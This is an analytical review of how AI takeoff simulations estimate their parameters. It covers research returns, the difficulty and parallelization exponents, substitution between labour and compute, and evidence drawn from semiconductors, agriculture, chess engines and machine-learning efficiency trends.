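# Estimating the parameters of AI takeoff simulations from expert judgment and other fields

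## What AI takeoff simulations need to know and cannot observe

An AI takeoff simulation is a quantitative model of how quickly AI capabilities grow once AI contributes to AI research. AI companies already use their own systems to write code and run experiments. Better systems make that research faster, and faster research produces better systems. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that this need not follow. Improvements to a technology usually get harder to find as it matures, and the loop can also stall for lack of an input that AI does not supply, such as computing power. Simulations are used to work out whether the feedback outweighs these obstacles, and how long the result takes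 to show.

Modellers take most of their equations from the economics of growth, but the numbers that go into them are harder to find. *AI Futures Model* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes one of the most detailed simulations and reports that only some of its parameter values rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". To reflect their uncertainty, modellers commonly use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they run the model many times, drawing each input at random from a stated range, and report the spread of outcomes.

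### The law of motion

At the centre of most of these models is an equation from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 work on technological progress in general. In the notation of Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, it reads:

dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a fixed level of AI performance takes half the computing power. dA/dt is how fast A rises. R is research effort, the combined input from people, AI systems and computing power, and δ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

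The parallelization exponent, λ, is the percentage rise in the pace of progress when research effort at one moment rises by 1 percent. People working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so λ is usually below 1. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the pace by only 41 percent. The difficulty exponent, β, sets how strongly further proportional gains slow as the technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A:

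g_A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

If research effort stays fixed while A doubles, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. With β = 1 it halves.

Nobody can read λ or β off a chart, but under one condition the data do give their ratio. Suppose efficiency has grown at a constant rate for some years while research effort grew at a constant rate g_R. Rising effort adds λ·g_R to the proportional change in g_A each year, and rising difficulty subtracts β·g_A. For g_A to stay constant, the two must cancel:

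β · g_A = λ · g_R, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A/g_R

The ratio r measures the returns to research. On such a steady path, it is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. If efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this kind of comparison, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for research effort. The central estimates that Tadepalli collected range from about 0.8 to 4.

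People supplied nearly all the research effort in the years those estimates cover, and R grew largely because companies hired more staff. Whether r is above or below 1 starts to matter when AI supplies the effort instead. On a fixed stock of chips, doubling efficiency lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ exceeds β, r is above 1 and every gain in efficiency raises the growth rate, so progress accelerates with no new chips or staff. If r is below 1, every gain lowers the growth rate, so progress slows.

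Some invented numbers show how much turns on this. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 7 percent less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, the equation reaches infinity after roughly seven and a half years. Raise β to 0.75 and r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 11 percent longer than the last, indefinitely. (No real technology reaches infinity. In the model of Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), returns worsen as software nears its physical limits.)

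r determines only the direction. Halving both exponents in the first example, to 0.3 and 0.25, leaves r at 1.2, but each doubling then saves only about 3 percent. A steady historical trend fits both cases equally well, even though the larger exponents imply a much faster takeoff.

### What goes into research effort

The equation treats R as one number. To compute it, a modeller has to say how labour and computing power combine, and this depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one research input replaces another. The usual formula, with labour L and computing power K weighted equally, is:

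R = [½·K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If both inputs are set to 1 today, R is also 1. If AI then makes labour unlimited while K stays fixed, research effort grows without bound when σ is 1 or more. When σ is below 1, the fixed K limits research effort to a maximum, which is 2 at σ = 0.5 and 16 at σ = 0.8. A modest disagreement about σ therefore becomes an eightfold disagreement about how much research unlimited AI labour could do. The computing power here is mostly experimental compute, which a company uses for research experiments rather than for final training runs or serving users.

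The same parameter also applies between research tasks. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks in AI research, in unlimited quantity, and people must do the rest. If tasks cannot substitute for one another, total research effort can only double, because the human tasks limit everything else. At σ = 0.61, the baseline in Tadepalli's model, it can grow nearly sixfold. Tadepalli also proves that, while any human-only tasks remain, r above 1 produces a self-sustaining acceleration only if the human-only share of the work also shrinks fast enough.

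Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher accomplishes. It gives modellers a starting point because it indicates how much AI already adds to R. The overall speedup, the factor by which AI progress as a whole accelerates, is usually smaller because progress also depends on computing power, which the tools do not increase.

The remaining quantity, research taste, is skill at choosing productive experiments and research directions. Limited compute for experiments restricts how much additional AI labour can speed up research, but better taste eases that limit by getting more out of each experiment. The AI Futures Project expects improvements in taste to be the main driver of any software-only intelligence explosion. In the fastest takeoffs its model produces, these improvements alone are usually enough to make each doubling of AI capabilities faster than the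 last.

### The models

Four simulations recur in this literature. Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model has separate production functions for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* reports median results of human-level AI in 2045 and a takeoff of 3.6 years, measured from AI that could do 20 percent of cognitive work to AI that could do all of it. These estimates are now outdated because computing power and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected.

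Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model of the whole economy, in which investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these automate labour, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. Epoch AI recommends it for broad qualitative patterns and calls its quantitative predictions "substantially more uncertain and unreliable".

The AI Futures Model simulates AI research in three stages: the automation of coding, the automation of research taste, and what happens after people are no longer needed. The December 2025 version has 33 parameters, according to Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa found the model hard to follow and built a smaller one with 8. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents this smaller model, which leaves out research taste and allows no substitution between tasks.

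A smaller model has fewer parameters to estimate, but they are no easier to estimate. Kwa describes the eight inputs as "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around. Leaving a parameter out also amounts to an assumption about it. A model that omits research taste is of little use for predicting what happens once AI has more of it than people do, so Kwa presents the model as a forecast of when automation arrives and makes no claim about the takeoff that follows.

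### Why the numbers are missing

Some parameters describe conditions that have not occurred. No company has had a thousand times its present research labour on the same chips, so nobody has measured σ in that range. The problem is milder for returns to research. The ratio g_A/g_R comes from years of steady growth with an expanding human staff, but modellers apply it to a period in which AI does the work and growth may not be steady. Cunningham and colleagues do not expect the formula to hold if AI disrupts steady growth. Simulations are also hard to check against the past. Kwa wanted to test the METR model on data from before 2026 but concluded that this was probably not feasible, because AI had automated so little research before 2025.

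This may be changing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November 2026 forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. All of them now think that an AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, some of these parameters will soon be measurable, although a year of data on accelerating progress is little evidence from which to estimate an exponent.

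Several of the quantities also have no natural units. There is no agreed scale for "the level of AI technology", for example. Cunningham and colleagues define A by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Tadepalli is mainly interested in the computing power needed to run one, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can run. The choice affects r. If someone measured progress with an index that doubles only when efficiency quadruples, their g_A and r would be half as large and the threshold for acceleration would be ½ instead of 1, though nothing about the world would be different. An estimate of r therefore bears on takeoff only if a doubling of A, as measured, doubles the supply of AI research labour. Tadepalli states the conditions for acceleration as ratios of growth rates because a scale that appears on both sides of a comparison cancels.

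Capability is worse than efficiency in this respect. Modellers often measure it by an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), an August revision of the AI Futures Model, says it is unclear which time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether any finite one would. The revised model therefore also uses coding uplift and company revenue to measure capability.

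Cunningham and colleagues had the same problem when they needed to know how much research effort rises with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They had "almost no evidence", because studies of uplift do not report their results on such a scale, so they solved for the break-even value instead. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 15 percent. They estimated an increase of about 9 percent from the productivity gains that Anthropic's engineers reported, and they think this is probably too high. This is a sensible way to handle an unknown, but errors in the other inputs, including r, also affect the break-even value.

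The remaining obstacle is secrecy. The growth of research effort, g_R, is an average of the growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues list what is publicly known about each. The available headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff, and they found no data on spending to run AI researchers. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Without the spending shares, Cunningham and colleagues could not convert this into a value of g_R, so they left it out of their calculation. Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but as Tadepalli notes, it published only the totals. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration was also published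 without some of its key evidence, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

These obstacles call for different remedies. Companies could end the secrecy by publishing, and careful definitions remove much of the trouble with units. For conditions that have not occurred, modellers can only reason from conditions that have. They draw on:

- the history of analogue domains, such as semiconductors, whose progress and research effort both have long records
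- measured progress in software and machine learning, set against the growth of research effort
- surveys that ask researchers how much AI speeds up their work
- experiments and workplace records that measure the speedup
- structured elicitation, in which experts give probabilities for the value of a parameter
- fitting, or choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces past data

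## Evidence from semiconductors and other industries that ideas get harder to find

AI research has no long public record of effort and results, but several older industries do. Much of what takeoff modellers know about those records comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results for computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the US economy. In almost every case effort rose steeply while growth held steady or slowed.

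### How the study measures effort and results

Headcounts are a poor measure of research effort because researchers differ in skill and use equipment. Bloom and colleagues therefore divided research spending by the average wage of highly skilled workers. Clancy, in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, describes the result as the number of brains an industry could hire with its whole research budget. Research productivity is then the technology's growth rate divided by this number, or g_A/R in the notation above. If a fixed number of researchers could sustain a fixed growth rate, this ratio would stay constant.

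Progress in chips is measured by density, the number of transistors on a chip. Density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, a regularity known as Moore's law. That is 35 percent a year in logarithmic terms, or 41 percent compounded annually. Over the same period, the research effort of chip makers and their equipment suppliers rose about 18-fold. Because density grew at a steady rate, research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year.

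Research productivity for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields fell by roughly 5 percent a year. Bloom and colleagues found declines of a similar size for cancer and heart disease, measuring research effort by scientific articles or clinical trials and results by years of life saved. At individual firms, research productivity fell by 8 to 10 percent a year. For the US economy, they used total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth slowed, so research productivity fell about fortyfold, or 5.1 percent a year.

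### From research productivity to r

Research productivity fell faster per year in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips are the less discouraging precedent for AI takeoff. Takeoff depends on how much harder research becomes with each doubling of the technology. Chips went through far more doublings, so research difficulty rose less with each one.

At one doubling every two years, 43 years contain 21.5 doublings of density. An 18-fold rise in effort is about 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives r ≈ 5.1, and the annual rates give the same answer:

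r = g_A/g_R = 35/6.8 ≈ 5

The steady-path formula does not quite apply to the economy as a whole, because the economy's growth was not constant. But with λ set to 1, the law of motion makes research productivity proportional to A^(−β), so it falls at β·g_A a year whether or not growth is steady. Research productivity fell by 5.1 percent a year while total factor productivity grew by about 1.6 percent a year, so β is about 5.1/1.6 ≈ 3.2. Bloom and colleagues report 3.1, which comes from unrounded growth rates. Either value gives r = 1/β ≈ 0.3.

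Bloom and colleagues report β for several other series, and each converts in the same way:

| Measure of technology | Yearly fall in research productivity | β (with λ = 1) | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry, 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| US farm productivity, counting US research, 1970–2007 | 3.7% | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| US farm productivity, counting world research, 1980–2010 | 5.5% | 3.3 | 0.3 |
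| US economy, 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.3 |

The medical results do not convert, because years of life saved are additions to health and there is no level of technology to double.

After each doubling of chip density, the semiconductor industry needed 14 percent more research effort to keep density growing at the same rate. After a doubling of its productivity, the US economy would need more than eight times as much research effort to keep productivity growing at the same rate. Suppose a modeller runs the law of motion with the β from each case and changes nothing else. In both runs, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With the chip value, each doubling takes 43 percent less time than the one before, and efficiency becomes infinite after about 14 months. With the economy-wide value, the second doubling takes over two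 years and the third takes about nine years.

### Disputes over output

Bloom and colleagues assume that constant research effort normally produces a constant percentage growth rate, which some economists find odd. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on a draft of their paper that put the rise in chip research at 25-fold, notes that chips had by then become some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones combined, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, saying that in some senses a more accurate title would be "Is Exponential Growth Getting Harder to Achieve?"

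This seems a fair criticism of the word "harder", but it does not affect r. A takeoff model needs to use proportional growth, because the supply of AI researchers rises in proportion to efficiency, regardless of how many doublings came before.

The choice between density and other measures matters more. Using the productivity of the whole semiconductor industry instead of density halves r. A takeoff model needs computing power per dollar, which neither series measures exactly.

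*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) poses a more serious challenge to the economy-wide figure. It uses census records of US firms from 1977 to 2021 and reproduces the basic pattern, in which research inputs rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. It then separates the link from research to ideas, measured by patents, from the link from ideas to growth. Patents per research dollar rose across all US firms. They fell among the listed companies in Compustat, a commercial database, though patents weighted by quality rose even there. When a firm raised its research spending by 1 percent, its patents rose by 0.26 percent at the start of the period and by 0.48 percent at the end. The link from patents to growth did not weaken either, and the decline was in the growth that remained after accounting for patents.

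Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only some of firms' ideas, and their estimates are not causal. They also object that a modeller who can choose a different β for each industry and period can make the equation match any data, so a good fit is weak evidence for the mechanism β is supposed to describe. Regulation, market structure or weaker spillovers between firms could produce the same slowdown. If one of these is the cause, the economy-wide r of 0.3 understates the returns to research.

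The 0.3 estimate may also be too high, because some of the productivity growth behind it may not have come from research. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) calls the quantity corresponding to r the "degree of increasing returns", and long-run growth equals this multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. Jones argues that US growth has run well above that long-run rate for more than fifty years, partly because people became better educated and the economy put its workers and capital to better use. Any of these gains that show up in measured productivity did not come from research. This correction and the previous one work in opposite directions, and nobody has worked out their combined effect, so 0.3 is best read as a rough figure for an economy in which much besides research was changing.

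Neither problem applies to chip density, which is a physical count that regulation and schooling affect only through the research itself. Crop yields are also a physical measure, but weather and pests affect them. An OECD review reports that broader measures of US farm productivity also show a slowdown, and that climate and pests do not easily explain it.

### Disputes over effort and timing

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, nearly replicated the aggregate result from Bloom and colleagues. Using their own series for research spending and a price index built for research, they found that growth per unit of effort fell 38-fold between 1935 and 2005. They put the corresponding figure from Bloom and colleagues at 42. But they reject the inference that researchers became less productive.

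One argument comes from agriculture, where research takes years to produce a usable crop variety and farmers take more years to adopt it. The variety then loses its value as pests evolve or better varieties replace it. Standard models in that field assume that a year's research has effects for 35 or 50 years and none after that. In such a model, a constant amount of research eventually produces no growth, because new discoveries only replace those that have worn out. Growth then requires rising effort even if researchers are as productive as ever.

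This is a strong objection to the title of the original paper, but it matters less for r. Suppose that efficiency A equals K^b, where K is a stock of knowledge that research adds to and that decays at a rate d. If research effort R grows steadily, K grows at the same rate and efficiency grows b times as fast, so g_A/g_R is b. Now suppose that AI supplies the research effort on a fixed stock of chips, so that R is proportional to A. In suitable units, the growth rate of K is K^(b−1) − d, which rises as K grows only if b is above 1. The ratio and its threshold are therefore the same as without decay. Decay changes only the outcome below the threshold, where progress stops completely at some level of K.

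Lags also matter less for AI than for wheat. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that an improved AI system can be used for AI research almost immediately. But where effort grows unevenly, even a one-year lag can distort an estimate that matches each year's results to the same year's spending.

The spending figures are also uncertain. One draft of the Bloom paper put the rise in chip research at more than 75-fold, against 18-fold in the published version. With the same 21.5 doublings of density, a 75-fold rise gives r ≈ 3.5. That is a large change in a model input, but r is still far above 1. For r to equal 1, research effort would have had to rise as much as density did, about three-million-fold. The farm figures in the table are similarly sensitive to whether foreign research is counted, but they stay below 1 either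 way.

Dividing research spending by a skilled wage can also mismeasure research effort. Alston and Pardey call it perilous to assume that labour is the only research input, or that it moves in proportion to spending divided by wages. The assumption is riskier for AI companies because they spend much of their research budget on computing power, whose price falls quickly while wages do not. Suppose a company's research spending and wages both stay flat for a year, two thirds of the spending goes on computing power, and the price of computing power halves. The wage method records no change in effort, although the company gets twice as much computing power, so it underestimates g_R and overestimates r. Cunningham and colleagues would deflate spending with an index that covers all research inputs, but no ready-made index fits AI research.

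Some of the progress in chips may come from manufacturers' experience with production rather than from research. Chip output grew along with research spending, so a simple comparison of trends cannot separate their effects. If production experience accounts for part of the gain, crediting all of it to research overstates r. Experience would have to explain about four fifths of the doublings in density to bring r for chips down to 1. That seems like too much, since factories learn to make an existing design with fewer defects, but fitting twice as many transistors on a chip usually takes new designs and new equipment. A smaller share is quite plausible, and it matters for takeoff because extra AI researchers would not bring production experience with them.

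### Slow growth as evidence about fast growth

In the US economy, productivity grew by 1 or 2 percent a year and research effort by 4 or 5 percent. In a takeoff, both would grow far faster. Chan and colleagues cite chips, agriculture and drug development as evidence of diminishing returns, but they also note how much slower growth was in these fields than it would be in a takeoff. If AI did all AI research, even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years, while the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

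In the law of motion, r is a ratio of two growth rates, so it doesn't depend on their overall speed. An industry that grows at 2 percent can therefore yield the same estimate of r as one that grows at 200 percent, provided λ and β are constant. Chip density grew steadily through more than twenty doublings, which gives some support for this assumption. But research effort doubled only about four times in that period, or roughly once a decade, whereas a 100-fold expansion would require between six and seven doublings.

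How fast research effort grows also matters in ways that r does not capture. An industry whose effort doubles in ten years has time to train newcomers, build laboratories and learn which projects failed, but when effort doubles in a few months, more of the work overlaps and some experiments finish too late to guide the next ones. These losses would appear as a lower λ, but only the ratio of λ to β can be estimated from slow, steady growth. Industrial history is therefore better evidence on whether progress would accelerate than on how quickly it would do so.

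### How takeoff models used the figures

Tom Davidson's 2023 model separates hardware research from software research, so he could use the chip record where it fits best, to estimate the returns to hardware research. He put those returns at about five doublings of computing power per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research input. For software, he relied on measurements of algorithmic progress. Later models have kept the separation. Slides by the economist Basil Halperin set out a model with separate research returns for software and hardware, and a further term for productivity across the economy.

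A high r for hardware can make growth accelerate in such models. The supply of AI researchers depends on computing power multiplied by software efficiency. If AI does all the research on both and spending on chips is constant, research effort grows at g_R = g_H + g_S, the sum of the growth rates of hardware and software. On a steady growth path, each field grows at its own r times g_R, so g_R = (r_H + r_S)·g_R. This can hold only if r_H and r_S add up to 1. If they add up to more, growth accelerates. An r_H near 5 is therefore enough for acceleration even if software research has no returns.

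That does not make a fast takeoff inevitable, because improvements in hardware feed back slowly. Chan and colleagues note that a better design takes years of manufacturing and construction to become installed computing power. According to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of AI that could do every human job. New chip plants would contribute little in so short a time. The software value therefore matters most for the fastest part of a takeoff, and the chip record can inform it only by analogy.

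The economy-wide r of 0.3 does not by itself rule out acceleration, because the threshold of 1 applies when the stock of chips is fixed. Cunningham and colleagues add terms to their condition for acceleration when AI raises revenue and companies spend it on chips and data. With those terms, research returns below 1 can be enough, though the acceleration depends partly on how fast companies can build.

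### Choosing an analogue

The objections above suggest that an analogue domain's output should feed back into research, or at least be measured in comparable units. The domain's records should cover most of the effort that produced the gains. It should have grown at roughly the speed the model will simulate, using a similar mix of people and equipment, and be at a similar distance from its physical limits.

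Semiconductors are a good comparison for AI in terms of output, because more transistors mean more computing power, which AI systems need to do research. A better corn harvest, by contrast, does not increase the supply of agronomists. Semiconductors also come closest to AI in speed of progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on its basic measure of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 94 percent a year in logarithmic terms, compared with 35 percent for chip density and under 2 percent for the economy.

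Semiconductors are a poor match for AI in how fast research effort grew. Chip research grew by about 7 percent a year, while Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at leading AI companies doubled or tripled annually between 2023 and 2025. Chip researchers also depend on fabrication plants and specialised machines, whereas AI researchers depend on computing power for experiments, and the chip record doesn't show whether these two kinds of dependence slow progress equally. The records of effort are good by the standards of industrial history, but the differences between drafts of the Bloom paper show how much judgement goes into them.

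Selection bias also weakens this evidence. Economists study Moore's law because it lasted, and they rarely study the many technologies that improve quickly for ten years and then stop. A young technology that is growing fast today, such as AI software, might belong to either group. An r of 5 is therefore probably too optimistic as a default for software. It is still the best available starting point for hardware, because the chip record describes the same industry and the only question is whether the coming years will resemble the past.

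A modeller who cannot decide between the analogues might sample r from the whole range of 0.3 to 5 in a Monte Carlo simulation. With a uniform distribution, r exceeds 1 in 85 percent of runs. With a log-uniform distribution, where r is as likely to fall between 0.5 and 1 as between 1 and 2, it exceeds 1 in 57 percent. The industrial record gives no reason to prefer either distribution.

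## Returns to research in software and machine learning

Modellers can estimate r from software itself instead of choosing an analogue. They pick a fixed result, such as a score on an image-recognition test, and measure how fast the computing power needed to reach it falls. They then divide that rate by the growth rate of research effort.

r is the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in efficiency divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor in research effort. If research effort triples every year, r is 1 if efficiency also triples, ln 3.5/ln 3 ≈ 1.14 if it grows 3.5-fold, and about 2.1 if it grows tenfold. Three of the four efficiency measurements that Tadepalli uses are between 2.5-fold and 3.2-fold a year, and staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Estimates from such figures are close to 1, so a small error can change the prediction from slowdown to acceleration.

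### The published estimates

Computer chess has the best data. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses records from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, to estimate r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Stockfish's developers test new versions and publish how many rating points a given speedup adds, so researchers can convert a gain in playing strength into an equivalent saving of computing power.

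Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, measured research effort in each field of machine learning by the number of papers published. They had only an average rate of progress for each field, rather than a series over time like the one chess ratings give, so they used Bayesian inference with weak prior assumptions. Their central estimates of r are 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. For reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error, their 90 percent interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71, which hardly constrains r.

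The exponents behind these ratios are less credible than the ratios themselves. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, which Ho and Whitfill consider unrealistic. Chan and colleagues still used both averages to calculate how fast a takeoff would be. Starting from an efficiency doubling time of 4.5 months, they found that progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. With the same ratio but a λ of 0.6, that speedup would take about three years.

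Two Forethought papers draw heavily on earlier estimates from Epoch AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared doubling times in different domains with the growth of research inputs and put r between 1 and 4. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in Forethought's simulation of a software intelligence explosion, started from 1.4, an estimate for the efficiency of training vision models, and adjusted it in five steps:

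- They raised it to 2.8, judging that one doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers, because it also yields more capable models.
- They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning.
- They lowered it to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing in their scenario.
- They lowered it to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get ever-larger hardware on which to find new algorithms.
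- They lowered it to 1.2 because returns should worsen as software matures.

The adjustments affect the estimate of r more than the measurement does. The first adjustment is based on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, and without it the same steps give an r of about 0.6 instead of 1.2. Davidson and Houlden divide and multiply 1.2 by three to get a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Under their log-uniform distribution, r is above 1 in 58 percent of draws.

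| Source | Basis | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times in several domains | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, adjusted | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Four efficiency measurements, company staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

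The ranges are not comparable because the chess and Tadepalli ranges are 95 percent intervals, Ho and Whitfill's are 90 percent intervals, and Forethought's are judgements. Only the language-model interval excludes 1.

### What counts as efficiency

Takeoff depends on inference efficiency (how little computing power a trained model needs to do a given task). Most of the estimates above use training efficiency instead, because it has a longer record. More efficient training lets a company build a more capable model, but as Chan and colleagues note, nobody knows how to convert the gain in capability into a number of researchers.

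Tadepalli gives inference half the weight and splits the rest among three measurements based on training. The last column below shows each growth rate divided by his figure for research staff growth, 0.86 a year in logarithmic terms.

| Measurement | Efficiency growth per year (log) | Weight | r from this measurement alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running models at a fixed score on science questions, net of hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
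| Computing power to train language models, 2012–2023 | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Computing power to reach a fixed image-recognition score | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale, 2012–2023 | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

The inference figure measures the right thing, but the evidence for it is thin. Hans Gundlach and colleagues inferred it from the prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025, and its 90 percent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold a year. Unadjusted prices would be a far worse measure. They have fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score, partly because chips improved and partly because companies spent more on training to make models cheaper to run. Gundlach and colleagues removed the effect of better chips, but they may not have removed the savings from extra training.

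The lowest figure comes from another study by Gundlach and colleagues. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They could account for a 6,930-fold gain, of which changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed 2,700-fold. The other changes contributed about 2.6-fold over eleven years. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is one of the scale-dependent changes. It saves a lot of computing power in large training runs but fairly little in small ones.

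Part of the measured progress in software therefore appeared only because training runs grew, and it would not continue at the same rate on a fixed stock of chips. Still, an r of 0.10 seems much too low for a takeoff. A company starting from today's chips would already be working at large scale and could keep finding designs that work well at that scale. A takeoff model needs the rate of improvement with scale held at that level, and none of the four measurements gives it. Davidson and Houlden's cut from 3 to 1.7 is an attempt to estimate this. They replaced a 9-month halving time for the computing power needed in image recognition with OpenAI's figure of 16 months, which they think comes closer to holding hardware fixed.

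Other omissions probably make r too low. Most estimates leave out better tools for models to use and improvements made after the main training run. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists a finding that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were as big an improvement as the transformer on some benchmarks. Reasoning models may also have sped up software progress, in which case a single average growth rate describes the period badly.

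These measurements of software progress also include gains from better training data. If better data produced most of the gains, more researchers might not produce more gains. But Ho and Whitfill point out that AI systems could improve data themselves, by filtering it or generating new problems.

### Whose effort counts

It is hard to decide which research effort to count because ideas cross between fields and institutions. For example, language models use residual connections, which pass information past a layer of a network and draw heavily on work in computer vision. Counting only papers on language would miss that work, but including all of computer vision would add many papers that did not contribute to language models. Staff figures from AI companies leave out university researchers.

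The effect on r can be large. Tadepalli's 0.86 comes from headcounts at leading AI companies, but research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23 percent a year, or 0.21 in logarithmic terms. Dividing the same efficiency growth by 0.21 instead of 0.86 gives an r of about 4.4. Ho and Whitfill also expect that including academia would lower the growth of effort and raise r, but they add that outside ideas may be less useful because nobody has tested them at the scale of the largest models. The right denominator is probably between 0.21 and 0.86, so r could be anywhere from about 1 to above 4.

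The periods do not match either, because the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, while the training-based efficiency measurements cover roughly the decade from 2012. Effort may well have grown more slowly during that decade, in which case r was higher than calculated.

### Growth in computing power

The most serious problem with these estimates is that computing power grew along with the research workforce. *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, a comment by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, estimates that algorithms improved 3- to 4-fold a year while labour, adjusted for duplicated work, grew 1.6-fold and hardware grew 4-fold. If hardware drove nearly all of the improvement, the returns to labour must be weak. Both inputs are still growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending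 on computing power is rising 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

Ho and Whitfill show how much this could matter. They assume that research effort combines labour L and experimental compute K with an elasticity of substitution of 1:

R = L^(1−ε) · K^ε

Here ε is the percentage rise in research effort when computing power rises by 1 percent. On a steady path, the formula for r becomes:

r = λ/β = g_A / [(1−ε)·g_L + ε·g_K]

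For OpenAI between 2022 and 2025, they put annual logarithmic growth at 1.1 for efficiency, 0.85 for staff and 1.3 for computing power. They set ε at 0.67, the approximate share of research spending that goes to computing power. These values give r ≈ 0.96.

When chips are fixed, however, r has to clear a higher threshold than 1. With ε near two thirds, doubling the number of AI researchers multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−ε), an increase of about 26 percent. Progress then accelerates only if (1−ε)·r is above 1, so r must exceed about 3. After dividing by three, the estimate based on OpenAI's figures becomes 0.32, and the one for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. All of Ho and Whitfill's estimates end up below 1.

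Dividing OpenAI's efficiency growth by its staff growth, while ignoring computing power, would give 1.1/0.85 ≈ 1.3. That is about four times the 0.32 that labour contributes under the formula, because it attributes all the efficiency gains from extra chips to researchers.

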